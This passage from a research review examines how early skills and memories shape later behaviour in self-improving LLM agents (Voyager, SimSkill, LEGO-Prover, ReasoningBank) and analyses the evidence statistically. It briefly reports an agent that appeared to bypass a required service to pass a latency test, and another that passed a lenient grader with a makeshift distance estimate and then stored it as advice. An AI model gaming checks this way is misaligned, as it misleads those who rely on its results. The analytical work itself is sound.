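The experiment shows that the choice of tasks strongly affects what the agent achieves, and so what it can store. It doesn't show whether the library affects the choice of tasks, because Wang and colleagues varied the curriculum and let the library develop from it. Their run without a library comes closer to testing this because it kept the automatic curriculum, but they report the items and tools the agent obtained in that run, not the tasks GPT-4 proposed.

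More recent work confirms that task choice matters, with a much less drastic comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What to Practice Next?*, study agents that practise on a fixed pool of tasks and extract reusable knowledge from their attempts. Their method, SPG-Select, estimates a profile $s$ of the agent's abilities, each between 0 and 1, from its successes and failures. It models the chance of success on a task as

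$$P(\text{success}) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(a \cdot s - d)$$

Here $a$ describes how much the task depends on each ability, $d$ is its difficulty, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The method then predicts how much each task would raise the estimates, and gives more weight to weak abilities:

$$g_k \propto e^{(1-s_k)/\gamma}$$

If an agent has two abilities at 0.2 and 0.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the weights are about 0.77 and 0.23. A predicted gain of 0.05 in the weak ability then counts for more than a gain of 0.10 in the strong one. The method also adds a bonus for tasks whose effect is uncertain.

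Zhang and colleagues compared the main version with uniform random choice on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, using three systems for extracting and storing knowledge. The main version had a higher average success rate on held-out tasks in all six combinations of benchmark and system, by 1.49 to 13.18 percentage points on ALFWorld and 0.93 to 3.13 on WebShop. Random choice did far less damage here than in Minecraft, perhaps because household and shopping tasks don't have to come in a strict order.

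SPG-Select doesn't read the stored knowledge either. A bad early skill can still affect which tasks it chooses, because failures lower its estimates of the agent's abilities, which tends to bring more practice where the agent is weak. That gives the agent more chances to replace the skill. A skill that works but wastes time doesn't prompt this extra practice. The main version periodically discards what it has learned about which tasks bring progress, but it keeps the stored skills.

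### Rewriting the prompt

The original Voyager prompt rules out building tasks because the critic had no images and so could not check the result. This limited what Voyager proposed more than what it could do. When people broke a building project into steps or criticised the result, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game).

Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, removed the restriction. They replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a newer model that accepts images, and supplied screenshots from the agent's point of view. In the curriculum prompt, they changed the player's goal to "build as many diverse things as possible" and the example task from obtaining a log to making a pole three blocks high. In 12 runs of 50 iterations each, the agent completed an average of 2.75 different structures. It succeeded at 39% of the building tasks it attempted.

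The new wording is the most likely reason for the change in proposals, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, since the model, the screenshots and the critic's prompt also changed. Smyth and Suglia ran GPT-4o on resource gathering with nearly the original prompts, with and without screenshots. Both versions took an average of 19 iterations to make a stone pickaxe, compared with 11 for the original Voyager. The equal averages suggest that screenshots alone made little difference to resource gathering. However, Smyth and Suglia don't report how often these versions proposed building something, so proposals under the old and new wording can't be compared directly.

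A prompt that is the same in every run makes runs more alike, so its influence is not path dependence. The agent in VoyagerVision is prompted to build from the start, but an observer who watched a single run might wrongly conclude that an early success with a pole had caused its preference for building. A prompt's wording can also make proposals depend more on history. Under one of VoyagerVision's new rules, the next structure should be "a small step forward" from what the agent has already built. An agent that follows this rule will propose different things after building a wall than after building a staircase, whereas Voyager's original rule about looking for rare resources would apply equally in both cases.

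### Proposers that read an archive

Some systems show the proposer part of what they have stored. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) keeps an archive of tasks rather than skills. It uses a language model to invent tasks for a simulated robot and write the code for each environment. The robot then learns the task through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). An earlier system, *OMNI* (2023), gave a model a list of tasks the agent already did well and had it judge which other tasks would be interesting.

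OMNI-EPIC starts with a few seed tasks. To propose a new one, it picks a task at random from the archive, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and puts them in the model's prompt as examples. Faldor and colleagues chose similar tasks over very different ones so that the model could use them as stepping stones. OMNI-EPIC then compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. The archive keeps both tasks the robot learned and tasks it failed to learn.

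The seeds could affect later proposals. Suppose the archive holds eight obstacle courses and two ball games, each task is equally likely to be picked, and the model always proposes something of the same kind as its examples. The next proposal then has an 80% chance of being an obstacle course. If the second check accepts both kinds equally often, the archive behaves like the urn from Page's paper, and its long-run mix depends heavily on the early tasks. Failures don't correct this, because failed tasks enter the archive too.

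The novelty check can counteract the effect. It might accept every ball game but only a quarter of the obstacle courses, because the archive already has so many. The chance that an attempt adds an obstacle course is then $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$, and the chance that it adds a ball game is $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. New entries are evenly split, although the examples in the prompt still favour obstacle courses four to one. In practice, the model can also propose something unlike its examples, which would further weaken the influence of the seeds.

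The clearest case of a proposer that reads a skill library is *SimSkill*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimSkill*, built an agent that teaches itself to use SUMO, a program for simulating road traffic. A component called the curriculum agent proposes each task:

$$q_t = C(\text{skills}_t,\ \text{knowledge}_t,\ \text{failures}_t)$$

The curriculum agent's inputs are the skill library, an index of pages of facts about traffic simulation, and earlier failed attempts. The agent looks for something missing and proposes the next task, $q_t$, to fill the gap.

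With Claude Opus 5 as its main model, SimSkill went from 5 seed skills to 150 in about 80 hours. Liu and colleagues sort the result into eight categories. The two largest, signals and intersections (30 skills) and the operation of freeways and road networks (31), make up about two-fifths of the library. Only 6 skills cover basic operations such as running a simulation. The seeds included creating an isolated intersection, but a single run can't show whether this led to the 30 skills for signals and intersections. Intersections are a large part of traffic engineering, so the agent might have proposed many such tasks anyway. The number of skills is also only a rough guide to the number of proposals, because a task can end without adding a skill.

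Two of the proposals show more directly how the library steers the agent. SimSkill already had methods for using traffic counts to estimate where journeys begin and end, but they all took the positions of the counting stations as given, so the curriculum agent proposed a task on where to put the stations. Later, it noticed that the signal-control skills either used plans prepared in advance or reacted to current traffic, and proposed a controller that would act on predicted arrivals. In both cases the library made the agent less likely to repeat itself, but also kept it close to subjects it had already covered, because gaps are easiest to notice between existing skills.

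In one case, SimSkill's library had nothing about bike sharing, so the curriculum agent wrongly inferred that SUMO lacked a feature needed to simulate it. The agent attempted a task based on this assumption three times, and a critic rejected each attempt. SUMO could simulate a fixed fleet of shared bicycles, but an error in the agent's own setup had made one of the features look unusable. The agent saved no new skill but wrote a knowledge page about what SUMO could do.

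The agent also learned a more general lesson, not to assume that the simulator can't handle a subject just because it is absent from memory, and checked such assumptions before later tasks. This corrected how the agent chose tasks, but only for that session, because SimSkill can't update its own operating instructions. The knowledge page should prevent the same mistake about bike sharing, but the agent could still make it about another subject in a new session.

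Other recent systems use the word "proposer" for a component that decides which skill to write. In *EvoSkill* (2026), it analyses failed attempts and has to review the existing skills first. It proposes an edit if one of them should have prevented the failure, and a new skill if none covers the problem. The proposer in *WikiSkill* (2026) starts with an index of stored knowledge, a record of how past skills affected results, and a summary of outcomes on a set of training tasks. Early skills can influence these decisions, but deciding to edit a skill doesn't change which tasks the agent meets.

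*SkillWeaver* (2025) is closer to Voyager. It proposes short descriptions of skills for a web agent to practise, such as identifying a pill with an online tool, and turns successful practice into Python functions. After 160 iterations, the library of functions raised success rates on the WebArena benchmark by a relative 25% to 38%. Those figures don't measure whether the first functions influenced later proposals.

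*Skill Self-Play* (2026) updates its library during training to prevent "curriculum stagnation". It also trains the model that proposes tasks and the model that solves them, so a change in the proposed tasks could come from the library or from the weights.

### Varying the library behind the proposer

None of these experiments gives copies of the same agent different libraries and compares what they propose next. SimSkill would suit such a test well. A researcher could remove the skills and knowledge pages on signal control from one copy and those on freeways from another, then collect fifty proposals from each without carrying any of them out. Because proposals also vary by chance, the researcher would need two batches from the same library to measure that variation. The agent would be filling gaps if the copy without signal control mostly proposed signal-control tasks, and building on what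 it had if that copy proposed more freeway tasks.

Swapping Voyager's skill library would not change the next curriculum prompt, so the researcher would have to let each copy of the agent work through several tasks before comparing proposals. The copies would start in the same world with the same possessions and task lists. A no-memory baseline would show what GPT-4 proposes when influenced only by the prompt, the game and its training.

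## Audits of whether later solutions reuse earlier skills

A flawed smelting program can spoil later programs only if the agent builds on it. If an agent fills a library but solves every new task from scratch, its early skills do little good or harm. Researchers have tested for reuse by removing the library and measuring how much worse the agent performs, and by searching later solutions for earlier skills. The results in Minecraft are quite different from those in mathematics.

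### Agents that do better with a library

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times with its skill library and three times without. Both versions made stone tools quickly, after an average of 11 prompting iterations with the library and 9 without. The library helped more at later stages. Iron tools took 21 iterations with it and 29 without, and only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs. That one run is thin evidence, because if the library made no difference, a single success among the six runs would still come from a run with the library half the time.

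Their transfer test is more convincing. They emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world, and gave it four tasks it had not seen, with a limit of 50 iterations each. The table gives the average number of iterations and the number of successful runs.

| Task | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
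| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, failed at all four tasks on its own but succeeded in four of twelve runs when given Voyager's library. The stored programs are therefore useful even outside Voyager.

The four tasks were new, but they began with steps that weren't. All of them require smelted iron, so an agent with a working smelting program has a head start. In this respect, Minecraft is close to an ideal setting for reuse. We can't tell from the test how the agent used the library, because removing it takes away both the functions GPT-4 could call and the examples it could imitate. Some direct reuse certainly happens, since several published sample skills call other skills.

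JARVIS-1 also did better as its memory of plans grew, but part of the improvement may come from repetition. When the agent needs an item it has made before, it can retrieve a plan for that item. This makes the agent better at old tasks but doesn't show that it uses earlier plans to build new solutions.

Agent Skill Induction (2025), a well-known example of code skills outside games, is a web agent that turns successful action sequences into programs it can run as single actions. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of skill evaluations, explains that the system admits a new program only after a test in which the agent completes the task, uses the program, and changes the web page by doing so. Every skill in the library has therefore worked at least once, but the test doesn't show whether the agent needs it again. The system's main gain over an agent with text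 skills also reflects several changes at once, including the test itself and the new kind of action. A drop in the number of steps is hard to interpret too, because one call to a program may contain several clicks.

### Searching solutions for old lemmas and functions

Mathematics is a convenient place to look for reuse because the solutions are formal text. LEGO-Prover, first tested with GPT-3.5, translates English proofs into a language that the proof checker Isabelle can verify. Its prover component writes the proofs using a prompt that includes a few retrieved lemmas, which are small proven statements that can serve as steps in a larger proof. Its evolver component proves new lemmas for the library and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. The developers reported that the growing library helped the system solve harder problems.

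Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined the logs that LEGO-Prover's developers had released. They counted a lemma as reused if it appeared word for word in more than one solution. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them, about 6%, were in the prover's prompt when it solved a problem, and exactly one appeared in two solutions. Since the prover might have changed a comment or some spacing, they also searched for lemma names alone. They found six lemmas whose names appeared in two solutions, and none in three.

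They found much the same in TroVE, which writes Python programs for word problems and saves helper functions. Its developers had not released logs, so the team ran it again on 3,201 test questions. The final libraries contained 15 functions, not counting import statements. Correct solutions reused two of them, a test for perfect squares (once) and a test for prime numbers (twice). A programmer could write either function in a few lines or import it from a standard package.

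The developers of LEGO-Prover had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that many skills can't be reused directly but help as reference examples. A search for exact text would miss that, so Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, added a measure of similarity. Suppose a lemma has $N$ tokens (here, pieces of text separated by spaces), and $d$ is the smallest number that someone would have to delete or replace for the lemma to appear within the solution. Adding text costs nothing, since a lemma is normally only a fragment of a proof. The degree of match is then

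$$s = 1 - \frac{d}{N}$$

If a lemma has 20 tokens and 15 of them appear in the solution in the same order, $d$ is 5 and the match is 75%.

A close match between a lemma and a solution doesn't prove that the prover used the lemma, because the same model tends to write similar text anyway. The team therefore compared the lemmas retrieved for the prover with lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved. If the prover uses the lemmas in its prompt, those should match its solutions more closely, and at high levels of similarity they did. But the difference disappeared when the team counted only lemmas that matched two different solutions. The prover appears to adapt lemmas from its prompt, but each lemma tends to be useful for only one problem.

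The study's 70% threshold was read from a related graph, not set in advance by the team. The graph shows the share of solved problems with soft reuse at each level of similarity. By 70% similarity, that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the point where it reached zero, 30–40% of solved problems still had a close match with some lemma in the prompt. A measure based on shared tokens would also miss a proof idea that the model had expressed in other words.

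Direct reuse was just as rare in these new runs, which used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. No lemma appeared word for word in two successful proofs. Among 189 proofs by GPT-4o-mini, the team found one lemma whose name appeared twice, and one of those uses was in a faulty step that the system's automatic corrections had replaced. Thirteen of the 189 proofs contained a retrieved lemma in full, so an inability to copy doesn't explain why reuse was rare.

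### What remained of the gains

In some of these runs, LEGO-Prover solved more problems than Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that has no library and converts each English proof directly. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and Draft-Sketch-Prove solved 23.1%. Both methods had 50 attempts per problem. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with GPT-4o and fourteen times as much with o3-mini, largely because the evolver runs alongside the prover. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues limited LEGO-Prover to the same budget as Draft-Sketch-Prove, its score with GPT-4o fell to 23.8%, within the margin of error of the simpler method. With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover solved fewer problems even with the same number of attempts (25.8% against 35.9%), and its score fell to 17.5% at equal cost.

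The original gain isn't evidence that the library was responsible, but it can still help a user choose a system. Zhang points out that a comparison without a matched budget is the correct one for deciding whether to switch a component on, because the component's extra computation is part of what the user gets. A user with money to spare might still prefer LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o.

In the 2024 study, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had already tried to separate the library's effect from that of the rest of the system. They gave each problem its own private library, so that nothing learned on one problem could help with another. On 12 problems, this version solved one fewer than the original. In TroVE, which generates 15 candidate solutions per question and picks the most common answer, they replaced the five candidates that import old functions with five that don't. Accuracy rose in three of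 the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, and fell slightly in geometry, where the library contained only import statements. They attribute the systems' gains mainly to repeated attempts, error correction and majority voting.

The experiment with private libraries matters for entrenchment because the text searches covered only the prover's solutions. The evolver could in principle turn an early lemma into a later one, and that one into another, without any of them appearing in two final proofs. Private libraries also prevent this indirect reuse between problems, and the system did almost as well with them. However, twelve problems is a very small sample, and, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge, a shared library has less material to draw on when there are few problems.

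They also raise the broader possibility that these systems can learn reusable skills but the test problems give them no occasion to. After reading the word problems, they suspected that the questions were too varied and that Python's standard packages already covered the common parts. This would explain much of the contrast with Minecraft, where thousands of possible goals depend on the same few steps, such as smelting iron, and no standard package performs those steps for the agent. An early skill can influence later ones only if later tasks need something similar.

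### A benchmark with more to reuse

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work), ordered from easy to hard. An early finance task is to find a company's cash holdings in a table. Later tasks use the same operation to calculate growth, judge whether a company can pay its bills, and finally compute its cost of capital with a program.

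To check that the tasks were linked, the team had a language model list the core skills each task requires. In 69.5% of tasks, at least one of those skills had appeared in an earlier task. On average, though, earlier tasks covered only 35.5% of the skills a task needed, so most of the work is new even here.

After each task, the agent receives feedback and can add or edit text skills. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, an agent that kept its history had a higher average score than one reset before every task, counting only tasks with valid output. But that history included earlier context and feedback as well as skills, so the skills weren't necessarily the cause.

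Guan and colleagues therefore ran a third version of the agent, which kept the context and feedback but couldn't write skills. They tested it with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three fields. The average scores were 0.469 for the agent that was reset each time, 0.585 for the one with context alone, and 0.582 for the one with skills. Written skills tended to help on tasks with a single correct answer and to hurt on open-ended ones, where the agent may have stuck too closely to earlier solutions.

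This result makes experiments that remove a skill library harder to interpret. An agent that loses its skills but keeps a record of its earlier tasks can still be influenced by them, because an early approach can persist in the context as easily as in a file. Here, only the agent that was reset each time is a no-memory baseline.

The models also built very different libraries. Across the five fields, GPT-4o (2024) ended up with 384 skills of its own, while GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) ended up with 205 and invoked them more often in later tasks. One of GPT-4o's skills only filters trading data by date. One of GPT-5.3-Codex's skills describes how to check that a figure taken from a financial table matches the question's wording, units and years, a procedure that could apply to dozens of tasks. Guan and colleagues conclude that the weaker model stores fragments of experience without merging them into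 general procedures.

A large library may therefore have less influence on an agent than a small one. GPT-4o might never reopen a poor skill it wrote early on. GPT-5.3-Codex seems to write better skills, but it also uses them more, so a mistake in one would have more chances to spread. The benchmark doesn't test whether the stronger model would notice and correct the mistake.

*SkillsBench* (2026) tests agents' ability to use skills separately from their ability to write them. According to Zhang, skills curated for each task raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. On three of those combinations, the benchmark also tested skills that the agents wrote for themselves, and the agents did worse with these than with no skills. So agents can follow good instructions, and reuse may be rare in other studies partly because the skills that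 agents store are poor. However, the curated skills came packaged with their tasks, so the agents didn't have to find them in a library built up over time.

### Influence without a call

The audits of LEGO-Prover and TroVE check the text of a solution for traces of a skill, but instructions can influence an agent without leaving traces there. For example, an agent could follow an instruction to run the tests before finishing, and the finished program would look no different.

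*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up an online shop's checkout. Without a skill, its checkout responded in 7 milliseconds but failed because it appeared to have bypassed a service it was supposed to contact. When the agent was given cleaned-up records of earlier attempts, its checkout contacted the service but took 915 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. A skill written from the same records contained the advice to start requests early and wait for their results late. Although the skill gave the agent no function to call, the agent followed it closely, rearranging the requests and passing at about 710 milliseconds.

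To find out how common this is, the team compared 528 sets of three runs. In each set, the agent attempted the same task once with no added experience, once with records of earlier attempts, and once with a skill written from those attempts. A language model read excerpts from all three runs and labelled how the skill had affected the agent. It labelled 65.7% of the skill runs as "procedural anchoring", meaning the skill gave the agent a usable order of steps, choice of tools or plan for checking its work. It labelled only 4.5% as cases where the skill supplied missing knowledge.

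The 65.7% is a share of runs, about 347 of them, not a share of the improvement. Agents with skills succeeded in 327 runs and agents without any added experience in 312, so the improvement is only 15 runs, or 2.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.3 to 8.0). In most of the runs with this label, the agent may have followed the skill and reached the same result it would have reached without it.

The label also seems to be biased by whether the agent was given a skill. The judge described 48.7% of the runs without added experience as clean successes by the agent alone, but only 0.2% of the runs with a skill, which would mean that an agent given a skill almost never succeeds without its help. It also classed 10.4% of the runs without added experience as successes guided by a skill. Some of the test environments may have contained skills of their own, or the judge may have been wrong. People checked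 the categories and the examples behind them and agreed with the model's grouping in 95.8% of cases, but they didn't check all the labels in the 528 comparisons.

Another part of the study bears more directly on path dependence, and it relies on test results rather than the judge's labels. Jiang and colleagues varied how many of the five earlier attempts behind each skill had succeeded. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 59% of a set of command-line tasks with no skill, 75% with skills written from five successes, and 52% with skills written from five failures. On all three benchmarks, both agents they tested did better with skills from successes than with no skill, and worse with skills from failures.

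An agent that writes skills from whatever happens first could gain or lose a good deal by chance. Voyager's rule of storing only successes protects it from the worst losses. But in the study, agents used each skill only on the task it came from and did not write further skills. The study shows that a skill's origin affects the next attempt at the same task, but not that the effect lasts or carries over to different tasks.

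Counting how often an agent opens skills can also overstate how much reuse contributes to its success. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues put the right skill among 4 to 99 others and let the agent choose which to open. As the collection grew, the share of opened skills that were the right one fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the success rate changed little, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Related skills may have contained enough of the same advice, or many of the tasks may not have depended on a skill.

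### What the comparisons can identify

Zhang distinguishes five things that an evaluation might measure: which skills the agent can see, which ones a search ranks highly, which ones it opens or runs, whether it follows them, and whether it succeeds. These don't always occur in sequence. The names and descriptions of skills can alter an agent's behaviour even if it never opens one, and one study he reviews describes tasks that an agent failed after receiving a library from which it had read nothing. (That study ran each condition only once per task, so some of these failures may be chance.)

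A comparison with and without a library, like Wang and colleagues' test of Voyager, therefore estimates the total effect of having the library, however it arises. Zhang shows that looking only at the runs in which the agent opened a skill can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of using one, even if a researcher pairs each of those runs with a run on the same task without the library.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on every task, with or without a library, and happens to open a skill only in runs that succeed. If an audit selects the runs in which the agent opened a skill, all of them are successes, while the paired runs without the library succeed half the time. The library then appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points, although it has no effect. If the agent instead opens a skill after making a mistake, those runs will look worse than the rest, and a harmless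 skill will seem to be the cause.

Counting the tasks that an agent solves without a library but fails with one is also an unreliable measure of harm. With the same useless library and independent runs, $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$ of pairs will show this result. Running each version three times and comparing the averages doesn't help much, since the version with the library will still do worse on about 34% of tasks. Anecdotes about an agent failing because of an old skill need the same caution.

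To isolate the effect of opening a skill, a researcher would have to intervene when the agent chooses whether to load it. Two copies of the agent would start from the same point in a task, with the same skill descriptions and remaining budget, but only one would load the skill. Comparing their results over many runs would show what the skill's contents add. Adding a third copy that sees no descriptions and loads no skill would show what the descriptions contribute by themselves.

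Zhang considers *SkillApt* (2026) the closest existing approach to this. It uses matched runs with and without a skill to learn when loading one is worthwhile. In its final test, it loaded a skill only 31.5% of the time but had the same overall accuracy (83.8%) as a system that always loaded the top-ranked skill.

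## Experiments that repeat a run or reorder its tasks

An experiment that reorders an agent's tasks has to separate the effect of order from the effect of chance. Suppose a researcher tries several orders, runs the agent $R$ times in each, and averages the scores for each order. Those averages will differ for two reasons:

$$\text{variance between orders} = \sigma_{\text{order}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}$$

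Here $\sigma_{\text{order}}$ is the standard deviation due to task order, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs with the same order. With one run per order, an observed standard deviation of 3 points could come from order, chance, or both.

Scores can vary considerably by chance, even when an agent stores nothing. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

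### Repeated runs on web tasks

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for both effects with two well-known experience memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory writes short workflows from successful attempts and includes all of them in the prompt for every later task. ReasoningBank writes up to three short lessons after each task, whether or not the agent succeeded, and retrieves the most relevant ones later.

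The tasks came from three benchmarks in which an agent operates websites through a browser. WebArena has 812 tasks on an online shop, the shop's administration pages, the coding site GitLab, a Reddit-style forum and a map. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that involve images, and SCUBA has 267 usable tasks in customer-management software. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was the agent and also wrote the memories. Ye and colleagues gave the memory writer the benchmark's result for each attempt, so the agent couldn't grade itself too generously and store a failure as a success.

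Each system ran three times in the benchmarks' default order, as did a no-memory baseline. On the 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart for the baseline and 7.8 points apart for ReasoningBank. Comparing both systems with the baseline in each of the benchmarks' 12 domains gives 24 comparisons. The standard deviation between runs was higher than the baseline's in 17 of them, and more than 50% higher in 11.

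A memory could have this effect without changing any single task very much. When an agent stores nothing, a lucky success on one task has no influence on the next. When it stores a lesson from that success, many later tasks may go slightly better or worse together. If every pair of $n$ task outcomes has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

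With 180 tasks and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is multiplied by 2.8, so the standard deviation grows by about two-thirds. ReasoningBank's standard deviation on GitLab grew by roughly that much.

Three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, though. If two systems are equally variable and their scores follow a normal distribution, the first will still look at least 50% more variable than the second in 31% of three-run comparisons. Chance would produce about 7 increases that large in 24 comparisons, and Ye and colleagues found 11. The comparisons also share baselines. On SCUBA's administration tasks, the three baseline runs happened to score within 0.6 points of one another, which made both memory systems look several times as variable as the baseline.

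Ye and colleagues later doubled the number of runs for ReasoningBank and the baseline on WebArena, and ReasoningBank was still more variable in five of the six domains. The evidence is weaker for other models. Across the default task order and one shuffled order, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 7 of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, and in 5 of 12 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is about what chance would produce.

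The average benefit of memory was small. ReasoningBank scored 56.3% on WebArena and the baseline 54.8%, a gain of 1.5 points. If ReasoningBank made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur 23% of the time (p = 0.23). With six runs each, the gain was 1.4 points (p = 0.07). ReasoningBank's developers had reported a much larger gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of the tasks, but GPT-5-mini with newer agent software reached 55.3% on the same number of tasks without memory. A stronger agent may have less to learn from such notes.

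### The same tasks in a different order

Ye and colleagues then shuffled the WebArena and VisualWebArena tasks twice and ran each system three times in each new order. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Benchmark and system | No memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
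| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the no-memory baseline with tasks in the default order, but an average of 4.5 points below it across two shuffled orders. The spread within each domain suggests that the overall score varies by only one or two points from run to run, so a six-point drop is unlikely to be chance. The two shuffles gave nearly the same result. The default order seems to suit these systems unusually well. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better when the tasks were shuffled.

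The default order follows the tasks' identification numbers, and tasks with higher numbers tend to be harder. Ye and colleagues plotted the no-memory agent's success rate along the list as a moving average over 30 tasks. In two of their three plots, it starts at around 75% and falls below 40% once the task number passes 150. They suspect that the people who wrote the tasks began with simple ones. Real users don't sort their requests by difficulty, but an agent that follows this order gets an unplanned easy-to-hard curriculum and fills its memory with lessons from tasks it can do before it meets the ones it can't.

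This explanation fits ReasoningBank better than Agent Workflow Memory. ReasoningBank draws lessons from failures, so a series of hard tasks at the start could fill its memory with bad advice. Agent Workflow Memory stores nothing after a failure, so a hard start should only leave it with fewer workflows for a while and bring its score closer to the no-memory baseline. Instead, its score fell about five points below that baseline.

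### Two missing controls

The shuffles would be more convincing with a no-memory run in each new order. Ye and colleagues report only one set of no-memory results per benchmark and compare all three orders with it. They describe the baseline's tasks as independent of one another. If so, order can't affect its score, and rerunning it would waste money.

The tasks are independent only if the websites return to their original state after each one. Some WebArena tasks change a site's contents, for example by editing a product or posting on the forum. If nobody restores the site, the benchmark's answer to a later question about that product may be wrong. Shuffling the tasks would then change which questions come after which edits, and could lower the score of any agent, even one without a memory. Ye and colleagues don't mention whether they reset the websites between tasks or between runs.

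When Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank's drop came entirely from the shop, its administration pages and GitLab, where its average fell by 4 to 13 points. Its averages on the map, the forum and the tasks that span several sites stayed within a point of the default order. Agent Workflow Memory differs in what it stores and how, but under the shuffled orders it averaged within 1.5 points of ReasoningBank in each of the three affected domains. In the default order, the two had been 7.6 points apart on GitLab. ReasoningBank's scores in the same three domains also fell when Ye and colleagues ran it in the first shuffled order with GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such similar results from different memories and models could have a common cause outside the memory, such as altered websites.

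The pattern doesn't establish whether the memories caused the loss. Tasks on the forum also change its contents, yet ReasoningBank's performance held steady there, as it did on the similar sites in VisualWebArena. The affected domains are also the three largest, so the memory played a larger part in them. Running the agent without memory in the first shuffled order would do much to answer the question, and it would be cheap, since Ye and colleagues estimate that a WebArena run costs about $25. If this baseline also scored 50%, the memories would not be the cause of the loss.

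### A distance formula in the memory

Ye and colleagues read a sample of the memories that ReasoningBank had written. They were surprised that some memories from WebArena's map tasks mentioned the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere.

In one task, the agent had to check whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map site's directions page didn't show a route, so the agent took the coordinates of both places from the page's URL and calculated a straight-line distance of about 21.7 km. It multiplied this by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, which gave 28 to 29 km, estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes, and answered yes. For this task, the benchmark requires only that the answer contain "yes", so the attempt counted as a success.

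ReasoningBank then stored a lesson about using coordinates as a "robust routing fallback", with a suggested multiplier of 1.2 to 1.4. The agent retrieved this lesson in later map tasks. Runs differed in whether and when the formula entered the memory, apparently by chance, because the map site only sometimes failed to load. The earlier it entered, the more often the agent retrieved and used it. Ye and colleagues call such memories "contagious" and suggest that they may add to the variation between runs.

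This is close to what path dependence predicts. A temporary condition (a page that didn't load) led to a makeshift method, which passed a lenient test and stayed in use after the condition had ended. But formulas stored early are used more often partly because more tasks remain. WebArena has 109 map tasks. If each has a 20% chance of retrieving the formula once it is in the memory, a formula stored after the 10th task will be retrieved about 20 times, and one stored after the 80th about 6 times. This difference would appear even if using the formula never made its next use more likely. Evidence of reinforcement would require measuring the rate of use per remaining task, and whether that rate rises as the agent stores more lessons based on the formula.

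It is also unclear how much the formula lowered ReasoningBank's score. On the map tasks in the default order, ReasoningBank averaged 48.6% and its runs ranged over 8.3 points, compared with 53.2% and 2.8 points for the baseline. We would expect those figures if some runs kept using a poor method, but other bad lessons could have the same effect. When the route page really is broken, the formula's estimate is also better than no answer. Removing the formula from a run's memory and repeating the later tasks would have shown its effect directly, but Ye and colleagues didn't do this.

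Some of the other lessons were useless. ReasoningBank's instructions for writing memories didn't mention that the agent could only use a browser, so the memory filled up with advice to fetch data through APIs, which the agent couldn't do. Other lessons recommended asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, and an agent that followed the advice could keep issuing "wait" actions until time ran out.

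Unclear tasks and faulty grading also produced bad lessons. One task read "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." To pass, the agent had to find a page with a mouth guard for sale. Instead it gave medical advice without opening the shop, failed, and stored a lesson about asking patients for details before advising them. In another task, the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day. The grader accepted only "0", so ReasoningBank stored the advice to look for purchases under other accounts. Strict admission rules based on test results wouldn't have helped here, because the test result caused the error.

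### Giving the memory writer more information

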